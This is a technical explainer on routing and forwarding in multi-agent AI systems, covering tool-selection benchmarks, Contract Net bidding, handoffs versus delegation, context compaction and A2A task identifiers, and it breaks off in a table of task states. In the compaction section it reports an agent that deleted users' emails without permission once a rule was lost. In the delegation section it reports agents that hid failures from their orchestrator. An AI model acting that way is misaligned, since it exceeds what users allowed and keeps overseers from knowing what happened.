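| Model | 10 agents | 110 agents | 110, shortlist | Real requests, 110 | Real requests, 110, shortlist |
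|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 36.2 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 27.9 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 | 45.9 | 55.9 | 32.2 | 45.5 |

The models overlooked suitable tools more often than they chose unsuitable ones. To find out why, Gillespie and Perry tried a perfect shortlist, which contained every suitable tool plus random others. GPT-5.4 then scored 79.0 with 10 agents and 68.8 with 110. Better shortlists would therefore recover much of the loss, but even with a perfect one, the model confuses similar tools. General-purpose agents caused many of the errors. With the full list, 19% of GPT-5.4's choices were general agents picked for requests meant for specialists. The shortlist cut this to 4%.

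These scores understate how well the router would serve a user, because a router that picks Gmail loses points if Outlook would have done equally well. The average number of suitable tools per request also doubled as the catalog grew, from 1.6 to 3.2. A more practical measure is the share of requests for which GPT-5.4 chose at least one suitable tool. With all 110 agents, this was 69% without a shortlist and 80% with one. On real requests, it was only 60% even with the shortlist.

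*Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests the number of options separately from their similarity. The model chose the right tool 94.5% of the time when it was the only option, 93.5% when four random tools were added, and 69.75% when the four most similar tools in the library were added instead. This suggests that adding a weather agent and a translation agent would barely affect the assistant's routing accuracy, while adding a second travel agent that also books hotels would lower it substantially.

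Large catalogs are less of a problem when the descriptions are distinct. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues generated 1,000 Agent Cards, 150 of them close variants of others, and wrote each request so that exactly one card matched it fully. With all 1,000 cards in the prompt, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 97.6% of the time. In a harder test with 5,000 entries made from web passages, the full prompt was about 448,000 tokens and all 200 calls failed. A pipeline that first shortlisted at most 20 entries chose correctly 88.5% of the time. Newer models accept longer prompts, but sending the full list would still cost roughly 250 times as much per request as sending a shortlist.

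Other experiments mostly agree. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method's F1 fell as the library grew from 4,000 tools to 8,000 and then 16,000. *TRACER* (2026) found that three of four models did better when shown 5 of 128 tools than when shown all of them, with GPT-5.4 gaining 4.7 points. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 scored at least 3.4 points higher with the full list. A shortlist can leave out the tool the user needs, and a strong model may do better with the full list if it is short enough to manage.

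Word matching's results also varied between catalogs. It did about as well as the method in *SSR* on the web passages. But workplace tools share so much vocabulary that it scored 32.8 in Gillespie and Perry's catalog, below the 42.1 that GPT-5.4 got with no shortlist. These differences are a reason to test any method on the assistant's own agents. Gillespie and Perry say a shortlist becomes worthwhile at about 30 agents, but they expect this number to vary between catalogs.

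### Letting agents bid for the work

All these methods rely on descriptions that somebody wrote in advance. An Agent Card can tell the assistant that a company sells flights to Lisbon, but not whether a seat is available tonight. An older approach asks the agents themselves. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers in which any machine can act as a manager with work to hand out or as a contractor that performs it. Applied to the trip, the process would be as follows:

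1. The assistant, as manager, announces the task: a return flight from Boston to Lisbon. The announcement states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Each flight agent checks whether it is eligible and compares the task with others on offer.
3. Interested agents send bids with the details requested, such as the fare and the arrival time.
4. The assistant ranks the bids and awards the contract, early if one is good enough.
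5. The winner does the work, perhaps contracting out part of it, and reports back.

The main difference from ordinary routing is that the agent assigning a task and the agents that could do it both choose. In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicles. The managers want sensors of different types spread over an area, while each sensor prefers the nearest manager, and one exchange of messages takes both preferences into account.

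Smith also covered the case in which nobody bids. The manager can ask for an immediate response, and a contractor may reply that it is busy, that it is ineligible or that it ranked the task too low. If everyone is busy, it makes sense to wait and try again, but if nobody is eligible, the manager has to loosen its requirements. A manager that already knows the right contractor can skip the bidding and award the contract directly, and the contractor can refuse with a reason. FIPA (2000), the standards body behind the Agent Communication Language, later published a specification of the protocol.

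The Open Agent Architecture, a framework from the 1990s, took the opposite approach by putting a central agent, the facilitator, in charge. Its developers' guide, *Open Agent Architecture (OAA)*, describes how the facilitator keeps a record of what each agent can do. An agent sends a request to the facilitator, which finds others to fulfill it without the requesting agent needing to know which ones. The guide calls this "transparent delegation". The facilitator resembles a modern orchestrator with a private registry. This design is simple for the agents, but everything depends on one program. Smith designed Contract Net partly to avoid such bottlenecks, so that no single machine's failure could stop the allocation of work. Transparent delegation also has a drawback when money is involved, since a traveler may well want to know which company will hold the passport details.

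Bidding works better than a central router when the choice depends on facts that only the agents know and that change quickly, such as prices, spare seats or current workload. It also helps when several agents offer the same service or when nobody has a complete list of them. The job has to be big enough to justify the extra messages and the wait. A central router is better for small requests and for those that only one agent can handle. It also keeps the request more private, since an auction reveals details such as the user's destination and travel date to every bidder.

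Agents from competing companies have a reason to make misleading bids. A flight company could bid $580 and add the baggage fee afterwards. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) describes the machines in Smith's network as cooperating on a shared problem, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Bids can mislead even without such incentives. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tested bidding among agents built on models of different sizes. On search tasks, when the auction chose an agent with a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model, a 4-billion-parameter agent could have done the job in more than 60% of cases. The auction rarely chose an agent that was too small for the task, so it protected quality but wasted computing power.

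### When the hotel depends on the flight

The Lisbon request needs the flight agent first and then the hotel agent, because the flight lands on May 15 and the hotel stay should start that day. A router that returns an unordered set of agents, like Bala's, could choose both correctly and still send the hotel request too early. AgentGate's plans are ordered, but the model fills in the arguments for every step at once, before the flight agent has replied with the arrival date. The hotel step would probably contain May 14, copied from the user's message.

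Detecting that the order matters is also hard. AgentGate's backup rule looks for words such as "first" and "then", but the user wrote only "and". The order has to be inferred from what the two bookings need. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) calls a tool "premature" if it suits the request but lacks something it requires, such as a tool for updating a calendar event when the model doesn't yet have the event's identifier. Each of the 100 tools in its test lists the information it requires and produces. With such lists, ordinary code could work out that the hotel booking needs an arrival date, which the flight booking supplies. Agent Cards have no fields for this, so the assistant's developer must write the lists or leave the inference to the model.

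The safest solution is to route one step at a time. After each reply, the assistant calls the router again with the updated dialogue state, as the machining system does. The router first selects the flight agent and, once the itinerary arrives, selects the hotel agent with the correct date. This requires an extra router call, and the user has to wait for one agent after the other. The assistant can save some time by having the hotel agent search early for both possible arrival dates, as long as it doesn't book.

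Bidding doesn't solve this problem. Smith recommended Contract Net for work that divides into "relatively independent subtasks", but the flight and the hotel depend on each other. If the assistant auctioned them at the same time, it could get two excellent but incompatible bids.

### Five routers in a row

A request may pass through several routers. The assistant might send the Lisbon request to a travel platform, which sends it to an airline group, which picks an airline. The airline's router then picks a department, and the department's router picks the booking agent. If each of the five routers is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, about 77% of requests (0.95⁵) reach the right agent.

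The errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If all five routers fail on the same 5% of requests, 95% arrive. If no two routers fail on the same request, the failures add up to 25%, and 75% arrive. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when each router is right on 95% of all requests.

Routers may tend to fail on the same requests, since a vague request is vague for every router. Gillespie and Perry's three models came from two providers, yet their accuracy declined along similar curves. This is only indirect evidence, because models with similar average accuracy can fail on different requests. If half of each router's errors fell on the same 2.5% of requests and the other half were independent, about 86% of requests would reach the right agent.

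But the 95% figure may be too high for later routers. Developers usually test a router on clean requests, whereas each router after the first in a chain reads what another program wrote. If the travel platform drops the return date, the airline's router has less information to work with, even though the request came to the right place. The calculation should therefore use each router's accuracy on requests that every earlier router handled correctly. Multiplying these accuracies gives the exact accuracy of the chain, without assuming that the routers' errors are independent. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues measured a two-step case this way. The right entry was on the shortlist 95.0% of the time, and the model then chose correctly in 93.2% of those cases. The product matches the 88.5% they observed overall.

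Removing a routing step can help more than improving one. When Gillespie and Perry had a model choose an agent and then a tool within it, the first step included a right answer only 83% of the time, and the second step could not correct a miss. This two-step method scored 47.9, while choosing from a single shortlist drawn from all the tools scored 52.5. But the companies in the travel chain can't merge their catalogs so easily, and each may want to make its own decision.

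Another remedy is to check the results and send mistakes back. Hoang and colleagues damaged the first routing step in their machining system by removing about 30% of the hints about which tools to use. They then ran each query with and without a critic, an agent that reviews results and can order a retry. The critic restored all the missing tools in 61% of the damaged runs. If a check repaired the same share of errors at each of the five routers, about 91% of requests would reach the right agent, even if the routers' errors were independent. This is probably optimistic for the travel chain, because a missing tool is easier to notice than a plausible but wrong airline.

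The agent that finally receives a request can refuse work that isn't meant for it, as Smith's contractors could, and A2A also lets an agent reject a task. The harm from a routing error depends on whether the agent does so. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026), a position paper, breaks the expected loss from routing into the probability of a wrong choice and the severity of the mismatch. A hotel agent that receives a flight request will most likely reject it, delaying the user by a few seconds, but the wrong airline's agent may accept the request and sell the user a ticket.

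## Forwarding: what the chosen agent is told and who answers the user

After the router picks the flight agent, the assistant must decide what to tell that agent and whether to stay in the conversation with the user. Mistakes here can be harder to notice than routing mistakes, because the right agent may do competent work on incomplete instructions.

### Tool calls, delegation and handoffs

In a tool call, a model specifies a function and its arguments, and the surrounding program runs the function and returns the output to the same model. In delegation, an agent passes work to another agent but keeps the conversation with the user. In a handoff, the agent passes on the conversation too, so the new agent answers the user directly.

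If the assistant uses a fare search as a tool, it gets a list of prices and picks one. If it delegates the booking, the flight agent picks the fare and reports back, and the assistant tells the user. After a handoff, the user's next message goes straight to the flight agent.

| | Who talks to the user | What the other side sees of the conversation | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | the calling agent | only the arguments | the calling agent, which interprets the output |
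| Delegation | the calling agent | whatever the calling agent sends | the other agent for the work, the calling agent for the reply |
| Handoff | the new agent | usually everything | the new agent |

The last column describes how developers divide the work, not who is legally liable. A user with a bad ticket may well complain to the assistant's maker in any of the three cases.

Frameworks usually present all three to the model as tools, and they differ in what the surrounding program does after the model calls one. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes how this works in the company's toolkit for building agents. The developer lists the agents that may take over, and the toolkit gives the model one tool for each, with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls that tool, the refund agent takes over and by default sees the entire conversation. To delegate instead, the developer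 wraps the same agent with `as_tool()`, and the agent's output returns to the caller. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a handoff when the specialist should write the next reply, and wrapping when a manager should combine several results.

Other frameworks make the same distinction under different names. Docker's *Handoff Tool* explains that in its framework, the `handoff` tool takes only the new agent's name, while `transfer_task` delegates a piece of work and waits for the result. *Subagents*, from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, describes a design in which each subagent starts every job with an empty context and only the main agent remembers the conversation.

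Handoffs mostly stay within one company. Docker's handoff tool can only reach agents in the same configuration file, and Docker directs developers to A2A for remote ones. A2A suits delegation because the remote agent replies to the client agent, not the user. Fu-Hinthorn (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, writes that developers probably won't want a third party's agent to stay in charge of their users. If the assistant handed the Lisbon conversation to the flight company, the flight agent would have to recognize a question about the hotel and hand the user back. Until then, it could also try to sell the user travel insurance.

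The drawback of delegation is that the main agent rewords everything it passes between the user and the subagents. Fu-Hinthorn compared delegation with handoffs on 100 retail customer-service tasks, using GPT-4o and adding up to six unrelated subject areas as distractions. Handoffs scored slightly better throughout and used fewer tokens. Most of the errors under delegation came from the main agent's paraphrasing. Delegation improved by nearly 50% after three changes, including letting the main agent forward a subagent's reply to the user word for word.

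Each task needed only one subagent, which favors handoffs. For a request that spans several subjects, LangChain estimates that handoffs use about 14,000 tokens and a router that calls agents in parallel uses about 9,000. The Lisbon trip would gain less from parallel calls, because the hotel booking has to wait for the flight.

### The user who can't fly before 9 am

Suppose the user says early in the chat that they can't fly before 9 am, asks about restaurants for an hour, and then requests the trip. By then the chat is long, and the assistant's program has replaced the older part with a summary: "The user is planning a trip to Lisbon and likes seafood." The assistant therefore asks the flight agent for a round trip from May 14 to May 18 with one checked bag, without mentioning the 9 am limit. The outbound flight leaves in the evening, but for the return the flight agent picks the cheapest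 seat, on a flight that leaves Lisbon at 7:10 am.

That booking meets every condition in the request, so the flight agent correctly marks the task as completed. Neither company's software records an error. The user discovers the problem if they read the itinerary carefully.

The assistant could have forwarded the conversation in several forms:

| What the assistant sends | Does the 9 am rule arrive? | Main drawback |
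|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | yes, among everything else | length, distraction, privacy |
| A summary | only if the summary includes it | omissions that nobody notices |
| A rewritten instruction | only if the assistant's model recalls it and words it correctly | omissions and distortions |
| A reference to an earlier task | only if the flight agent can open that task and finds the rule there | needs shared access |

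References are the most compact option. An A2A message can list the identifiers of earlier tasks, so if the user gave the 9 am rule when booking with the same flight company in March, the assistant can point to that booking. The hotel company can't use such a reference because it can't open the flight company's tasks.

Access to the full history may not be enough either. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saved an agent's full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. On a benchmark that asks agents to replicate research papers, this worked about as well as an ordinary summary for two models with large context windows. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, and its score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

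### What summaries leave out

Replacing a long history with a shorter text is called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects "side constraints", which are instructions about how to do a job that leave its goal unchanged, such as the 9 am rule. They inserted such constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens and compacted the histories with several methods. On average, 17% of the constraints survived.

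The average covers a wide range. On longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. Ordinary chats with many turns were the hardest case. Far more constraints survived in short histories, about 90% in one set of 10,000-token histories. Marking an instruction as important helped somewhat, raising survival from 9% to 22% with one method.

Losing a constraint changed what agents did. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails afterwards without permission. The summary had omitted the rule in 28 of those 30. Restating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so a model can also break a rule that is in its context.

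Stronger models also lose constraints. Salle and colleagues gave agents coding tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and about two were missing after ten rounds of compaction. The experiment used only two programming tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. By the same pattern, a summary would usually keep "Lisbon" but often drop "not before 9 am".

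Task scores hardly changed with the amount of compaction for the two models with the largest context windows. The goal was fixed and the agents could reread their files, so they recovered most of what the summaries left out. Similarly, a benchmark that checks only whether the user got a ticket to Lisbon would not show whether the ticket was for the 7:10 departure.

To preserve the user's constraints, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any constraint from each user message into a separate list, which the program attached to the summary unchanged. More than 90% of the constraints survived. On two-choice test questions, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. The assistant could keep such a list and include the relevant entries in every booking request.

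### Summaries of summaries

A request that passes through a travel platform, an airline group and an airline may be summarized several times. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how this affects knowledge in 56 small text games with hidden rules. A 300-character note stating the rules was enough for an agent to win almost every time. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters.

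All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience was lost, and for most of the models, a chain of eight agents performed about as well as one agent after four rounds.

Liu then gave each new agent the full record of earlier rounds. This removed almost all of the loss, so the change of agent wasn't the cause. Next, Liu kept the 300-character limit but let whoever wrote the note read the full record. On the ten games where each model lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for a weaker model. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note rather than the full record. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open barely helped, but allowing 1,500 characters helped more.

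These results apply only partly to the 9 am rule, because Liu's agents had to work the rules out, whereas the user states the 9 am rule outright. Liu found that the chains were good at carrying a fact once it was written down. A correct fact in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was also correct in the next 89% of the time. Even at that rate, a fact has only a 63% chance of surviving four rewritings (0.89⁴) if the losses are independent.

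Liu advises keeping the original record and writing every summary from it. The assistant can do this with its own chat history, but the airline can't, because it has only what the airline group sent. If each company passed on a list of the user's constraints word for word, this would avoid repeated rewriting without exposing the rest of the chat.

### Rewritten instructions and missing reports

Most orchestrators write a new instruction for the chosen agent instead of forwarding or summarizing the transcript. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested whether this improves web research. Each request asked for several independent facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent had a search tool. In another, an orchestrator without search had to delegate each fact to an agent that ran the same model and could search.

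On facts from before the models' training data ended, both setups scored 77%. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating one 66%. The largest drop was GPT-5's on recent economic growth figures, from 89% to 35%.

The orchestrators' instructions explain part of the gap. One orchestrator was asked when the book *The Calamity Club* came out. It had never encountered the title, and it told the other agent to find "the most notable film or short film" of that name. Agents also failed to report problems. One couldn't open the World Bank's website because the site blocks automated visitors, but it didn't tell the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Some orchestrators relied on their own memory and rejected correct answers from other agents. Instructing the agents to report failures brought only limited gains.

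This comparison puts delegation at a disadvantage, because both agents used the same model and the second had no special expertise. The flight agent, by contrast, has fares that the assistant can't get elsewhere. The four models are also no longer among the strongest. The lesson that carries over best is that an orchestrator shouldn't add details the user never gave.

Orchestrators also commonly omit details that the chosen agent needs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator delegates programming to a coding agent through two free-text fields, "task" and "context". In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), it had a detail the coding agent needed but never passed it on. Among builds for compliance review, those with such an omission scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. The 9.9% is a minimum because it excludes details sent too late. Information can also be lost on the way back. In the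 diagnostic system of *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), a worker's finding is lost if the worker doesn't pass it to the component that writes the final verdict.

### Why not send everything?

Forwarding the whole transcript avoids omissions, and sometimes it works best. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had a second agent finish the work. The second agent always received the files, and in three of the four conditions it also received some account of what the first had done. The table gives the results when both agents used Qwen3.6-27B.

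| Account of earlier work | Tasks solved | Median steps | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Written summary | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |

Giving the chosen agent any account of what came before saved a lot of work. The full log gave the best results, although it made the opening prompt about nine times as long as a summary did. With another model, Devstral, the log had a larger lead over the summary, with 49.2% of tasks solved against 43.6%.

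A long history can also distract. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model directs robots on rescue missions. The system used 1.16 million tokens per run and succeeded 83.1% of the time when every call included its full history. When it used a summary of the current state instead, it used 0.41 million tokens and succeeded 98.1% of the time. The two experiments needn't conflict, because the coding agent read the log to learn why the files looked as they did, whereas old positions in a moving rescue are mostly out of date. The Lisbon chat has both kinds of history, since the 9 am rule still holds but the user may have changed the dates twice.

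The orchestrator's context is also limited. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues from one real incident that a subagent is useful mainly because it keeps material out of that context. For example, the assistant can tell the user about one fare without reading all 200.

Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold parts of the transcript when the other agent belongs to another company. The transcript may mention the user's bad knee, their employer and their $900 spending limit. The knee is useful for choosing a seat, but a flight company that knows the limit has a reason not to offer a $580 fare. OpenAI's default of showing the new agent everything is reasonable within one company but a poor choice when the agents belong to different companies.

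Developers can change such defaults with a filter, a function that edits the history before the next agent sees it. The example in OpenAI's documentation removes tool calls but keeps everything the user wrote. In the testing framework that UK AISI's *Multi Agent* documents, filters work in both directions, so a developer can also choose to return only the last message of the other agent's work. A filter limits what the flight agent knows but doesn't change its permissions.

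The best default for the trip is probably to send the flight agent a short instruction containing only the dates and the relevant constraints in the user's own words. The agent can ask if it needs more.

### Free text or structured messages

Even a constraint that arrives intact can be ambiguous. "Not before 9 am" could refer to takeoff or to arriving at the airport, and an agent in Boston might not know which time zone applies. A structured message replaces the sentence with a labeled field, such as `earliestDeparture: 09:00`, whose definition specifies takeoff in local time. Ordinary code can then reject the 7:10 flight before anyone pays for it. But both companies have to agree on the field in advance, and no travel schema has a field for everything a passenger might say. A2A allows a single message to include both the sentence and the structured field.

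Structure alone helps little. KC and Budathoki's structured notes did no better than plain summaries for two of three models, and Liu's ledger didn't help either. Structure seems to help when both sides can refer to the same things.

*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) takes this idea furthest, in a system that answers questions about repairing industrial machines. Its agents share a knowledge graph, a database of items and the labeled links between them. An agent requests information by sending an operation on the graph, rather than a phrase such as "repair procedures for the bearing". For example, the operation might be: start at part B-4521, follow the links labeled "addressed by" for one step, and return what is there. Each message also has a type, such as "request" or "inform", as in the FIPA language of the 1990s. Language models still interpret the user's question and write the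 final answer.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo compared G2CP with agents that exchange free text, agents that exchange JSON, and a single agent. All four systems used the same language models and the same synthetic graph of a hydraulic press, with 1,247 items and 3,892 links. The experiment used 500 synthetic questions.

| System | Correct answers | Tokens per question | Claims without support in the graph | Response time |
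|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents, free text | 67% | 2,847 | 23% | 4.2 s |
| Several agents, JSON | 74% | 2,134 | 18% | 3.8 s |
| Single agent | 71% | 1,456 | 14% | 2.1 s |
| Several agents, G2CP | 90% | 768 | 2% | 2.9 s |

Labeled JSON fields scored seven points higher than free text, and graph operations added another 16. In tests that removed one feature at a time, the limit on how many links to follow mattered more than exact identifiers: accuracy fell to 74% without the limit, compared with 82% without the identifiers.

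The team then tested 25 real cases from two companies and dropped four because the technicians judging them couldn't agree. G2CP found the right diagnosis in 18 of the other 21, and free text did in 11. G2CP failed on a custom-modified part that was missing from the graph, a noise too vague to match any entry, and a fault nobody had recorded before.

Two problems weaken the comparison. Ben Khaled and Monticolo say that only the message format differed, but G2CP also picks the types of link from a fixed table, whereas the free-text agents write their own database queries, so some of the gain may come from the table. They also define the token count as messages between agents, yet report 1,456 tokens for the single agent, which has no other agent to message. The saving of 73% relative to free text is more credible than any comparison with the single agent.

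The larger limitation is the shared graph, which takes 200 to 500 hours to build. A manufacturer might spend that much time, but an airline and a hotel chain share no such graph. The closest thing they have is flight numbers, standard date formats and airport codes such as LIS for Lisbon. The assistant can put those in fields and send the rest as text.

### Eon's router and its remote agents

Rachel Neriya Schifter's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how forwarding works in Buzz, a commercial assistant built by the cloud data company Eon. Buzz answers questions using a business's cloud inventory, sales records, support desk and call transcripts. It began as one agent with many tools and became a router that picks a specialist, passes on the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside the same service, so the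 router can reach them with an ordinary function call.

Three kinds of specialist had to run elsewhere:

- The triage agent holds credentials for Eon's production systems that Buzz shouldn't have, and engineers release it together with the backend.
- The "Eon agent" manages the agreed definitions of a customer's tables and metrics, and it changes when those definitions change.
- A customer's administrator may connect an agent that the customer's own team built, whose code Eon will never see.

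Eon could have written a private interface for each of the first two, but not for agents it had never seen. With A2A, an administrator enters an address and credentials for an agent. Buzz then reads the Agent Card and turns it into a tool its model can call. A separate setting controls whether Buzz may choose the agent by itself or only when a user names it.

The first gap was that A2A has no standard place for the user's identity. "Active customer" can mean one thing to the sales team and another to support, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Without the user's identity, the remote agent would treat every question as coming from Buzz. Eon put it in the context identifier, using the pattern `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent splits the identifier to recover the user, and the Eon agent then reads the data catalog with that user's access rights.

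This works because Eon runs both the client and the server. Under version 1.0 of A2A, clients should not invent context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them, and an agent that a customer connects would have no reason to recognize Eon's pattern. Eon, which still uses version 0.3, wants the protocol to include a proper field for the person asking.

The second gap, which Schifter calls the biggest, was the lack of provenance, a record of where an answer came from. If Buzz reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague can't check the number from the text alone. Eon therefore wrote an A2A extension that sends a structured envelope, `DataContext`, along with the answer. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, an extension that puts timestamps on messages. Each extension is identified by a web-style address, but there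 is no central place to look up what the address means. Another company's software can therefore use Eon's envelope only if its developers have already written code for it. Eon would like a registry to solve this.

The account appears on the blog of the foundation that hosts A2A, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. Schifter writes that A2A added failure modes instead of removing them, and that some of these failures reached users. Eon would still choose A2A, mainly because customers can add agents without waiting for Eon to release new code. Schifter advises other companies to decide early where identity and provenance will go.

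## Dialogue state: how protocols record where a conversation stands

Every message between Buzz and a remote agent carries a context identifier, so Eon could put a user's identity in it. The identifier is part of the dialogue state, the information a program needs to handle the next message.

Suppose the flight agent has issued the Lisbon ticket, the hotel agent is still looking for a room, and the user writes, "Actually, can I come back on the 19th?" People use the word "state" for three different things here:

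- the user's goal as the assistant understands it, which now includes a return on May 19
- the status of each piece of work, namely a finished flight booking with a return on May 18 and an unfinished hotel booking
- the text in a model's context window, which differs between the assistant's model and each remote agent's model

The goal and the status can conflict without any error. The flight task is correctly marked completed, but the user no longer wants that flight, so an assistant that checked only the status would report no problem. An assistant that relied only on its model's text might have the new date but no reliable record that it had already bought a ticket for the 18th.

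Pydantic's *fasta2a*, the reference for a Python library used to build A2A agents, describes a storage component that saves tasks and conversations separately. It keeps tasks in A2A's format, with their status, artifacts and messages, and keeps the conversation in whatever form suits the particular agent. A client that reads a task's recorded messages therefore can't assume that the agent's model received the same text.

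### The goal: slots, values and probabilities

Researchers worked on tracking the user's goal long before language models could hold a conversation. In the 2000s and 2010s, teams building telephone systems for tasks such as looking up bus times called this dialogue state tracking. The developer lists the facts the system needs, called slots, such as a trip's origin, destination, dates and number of bags. After every turn, a program called a tracker estimates the value of each slot. Speech recognition made many errors, so the better trackers kept a probability for every plausible value.

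A standard way to update these probabilities is Bayes' rule with an allowance for changes of mind:

b′(v′) = k · P(o | v′) · Σᵥ P(v′ | v) · b(v)

Here b(v) is the probability, before the new turn, that the user wants value v. P(v′ | v) is the chance that a user who wanted v now wants v′. P(o | v′) is the chance of the observed input o if the user wanted v′. The constant k makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

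Suppose a user is giving a return date by phone. The line was poor earlier, so the tracker assigns a 95% probability to May 18 and 5% to May 16. The system now transcribes the user's words as "make it the nineteenth". For illustration, assume that users keep their date 90% of the time and switch to each of the other two dates 5% of the time, and that the system transcribes "nineteenth" 80% of the time when the user wants the 19th and 2% of the time otherwise.

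| Return date | Before | Allowing for a change of mind | Chance of hearing "nineteenth" | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | 5% | 9.25% | 2% | 3% |
| May 18 | 95% | 85.75% | 2% | 29% |
| May 19 | 0% | 5% | 80% | 68% |

The tracker now gives the 19th a probability of 68%, which is too low to justify changing a ticket. The system should ask the user to confirm the date, and if it recognizes "nineteenth" again, the probability rises to 98.5%. A tracker that stored only the most likely value would have switched from the 18th to the 19th without recording the uncertainty.

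Researchers usually score trackers by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns after which every slot is right. The measure is strict, but a booking with the wrong date is useless to the traveler even if the cities are right.

The main weakness of slots is that developers must define them in advance. If the developer didn't include a slot for the earliest departure time, the tracker has nowhere to put the 9 am rule. Assistants built on language models usually work from the text of the chat or have the model write the goal as a JSON object, and either form can hold a constraint that nobody foresaw. However, these forms usually omit the probability that a value is correct. A field containing "May 19" looks the same whether the user insisted on the date or the model guessed it, so a developer might add a field that records whether the user has confirmed the value. When users type, the assistant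 can't mishear them, but it may still have to work out which booking a new date belongs to.

A2A has no field for the user's goal. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation lists four objects that the protocol standardizes: the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact. The flight agent's tasks describe the flight and the hotel agent's describe the room, so only the assistant can record the whole goal.

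### Who creates each identifier

A2A keeps its record of the work with the help of identifiers, most of which are long random strings.

| Identifier | Who creates it | What it labels |
|---|---|---|
| Message | whoever writes the message | one turn |
| Task | the remote agent | one unit of work |
| Context | normally the remote agent | one conversation between a client and a remote agent |
| Artifact | the remote agent | one output, within its task |

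An artifact's identifier only has to be unique within its task, so a client that will need to refer to an artifact later, such as an itinerary, should store the task identifier too.

The assistant can't choose the identifier of a new task. If its message includes a task identifier that doesn't match one of the flight agent's existing tasks, the agent returns a `TaskNotFoundError`. A client may, however, propose its own context identifier, and the agent may accept it. Under the A2A Protocol's specification, an agent that can't accept the proposed identifier must return an error instead of substituting its own. A silent substitution would leave the assistant sending follow-up messages to a conversation that doesn't exist.

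When the agent creates the context identifier, the client should treat it as opaque, storing and returning the string without interpreting it. LangChain's *A2A JSON-RPC* documents one way to look up the conversation, by mapping A2A's context identifier to the identifier of a LangGraph thread, which is a saved conversation.

A message from the assistant to the flight agent can include a context identifier, a task identifier, both or neither. The combination determines what the agent does:

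| Identifiers in the message | What the flight agent does |
|---|---|
| neither | treats the message as the start of a conversation |
| a context alone | can start a new task in the existing conversation |
| a task alone | continues the task and infers the context from it |
| a task and its context | continues the task |
| a task and some other context | must reject the message |
| a task that doesn't exist | returns `TaskNotFoundError` |
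| a task that has finished | returns `UnsupportedOperationError` |

Sending both the task and context identifiers is redundant, but it lets the agent catch some of the client's bookkeeping errors. Suppose the flight company is handling separate trips for two users. If the assistant attaches one user's task to the other's context, the flight agent rejects the message. The check doesn't help when one user is booking two tickets in one conversation, perhaps for themselves and a colleague. Both tasks then share a context, so an answer about bags can go to the wrong ticket without causing an error.

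At least one published variant of A2A reverses the rule about who creates the task identifier. EMQX's *MQTT transport* describes how to carry A2A messages over MQTT, a lightweight messaging system. It requires the client to create a random identifier for each new task and notes that this departs from the core specification. The client can save the identifier before sending the request, so it can still refer to the task if the reply never arrives. But an agent following the core rules would look for an existing task with that identifier and return an error, so a program connecting the two versions has to translate between them.

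### Nine task states

A task's status consists of a state and, optionally, a message and a time. Version 1.0 defines nine values for the state, which Google Cloud lists in its reference.

| State | Type | What it could mean for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | unknown | the assistant can't tell how the booking stands |
| Submitted | in progress | the flight agent has acknowledged the request |
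| Working | in progress | the agent is comparing fares |
| Input required | interrupted | the agent needs the number of bags |
| Auth required | interrupted | the agent needs a login or permission |
| Completed | terminal | the agent has issued the ticket |
| Failed | terminal | an error stopped the booking |
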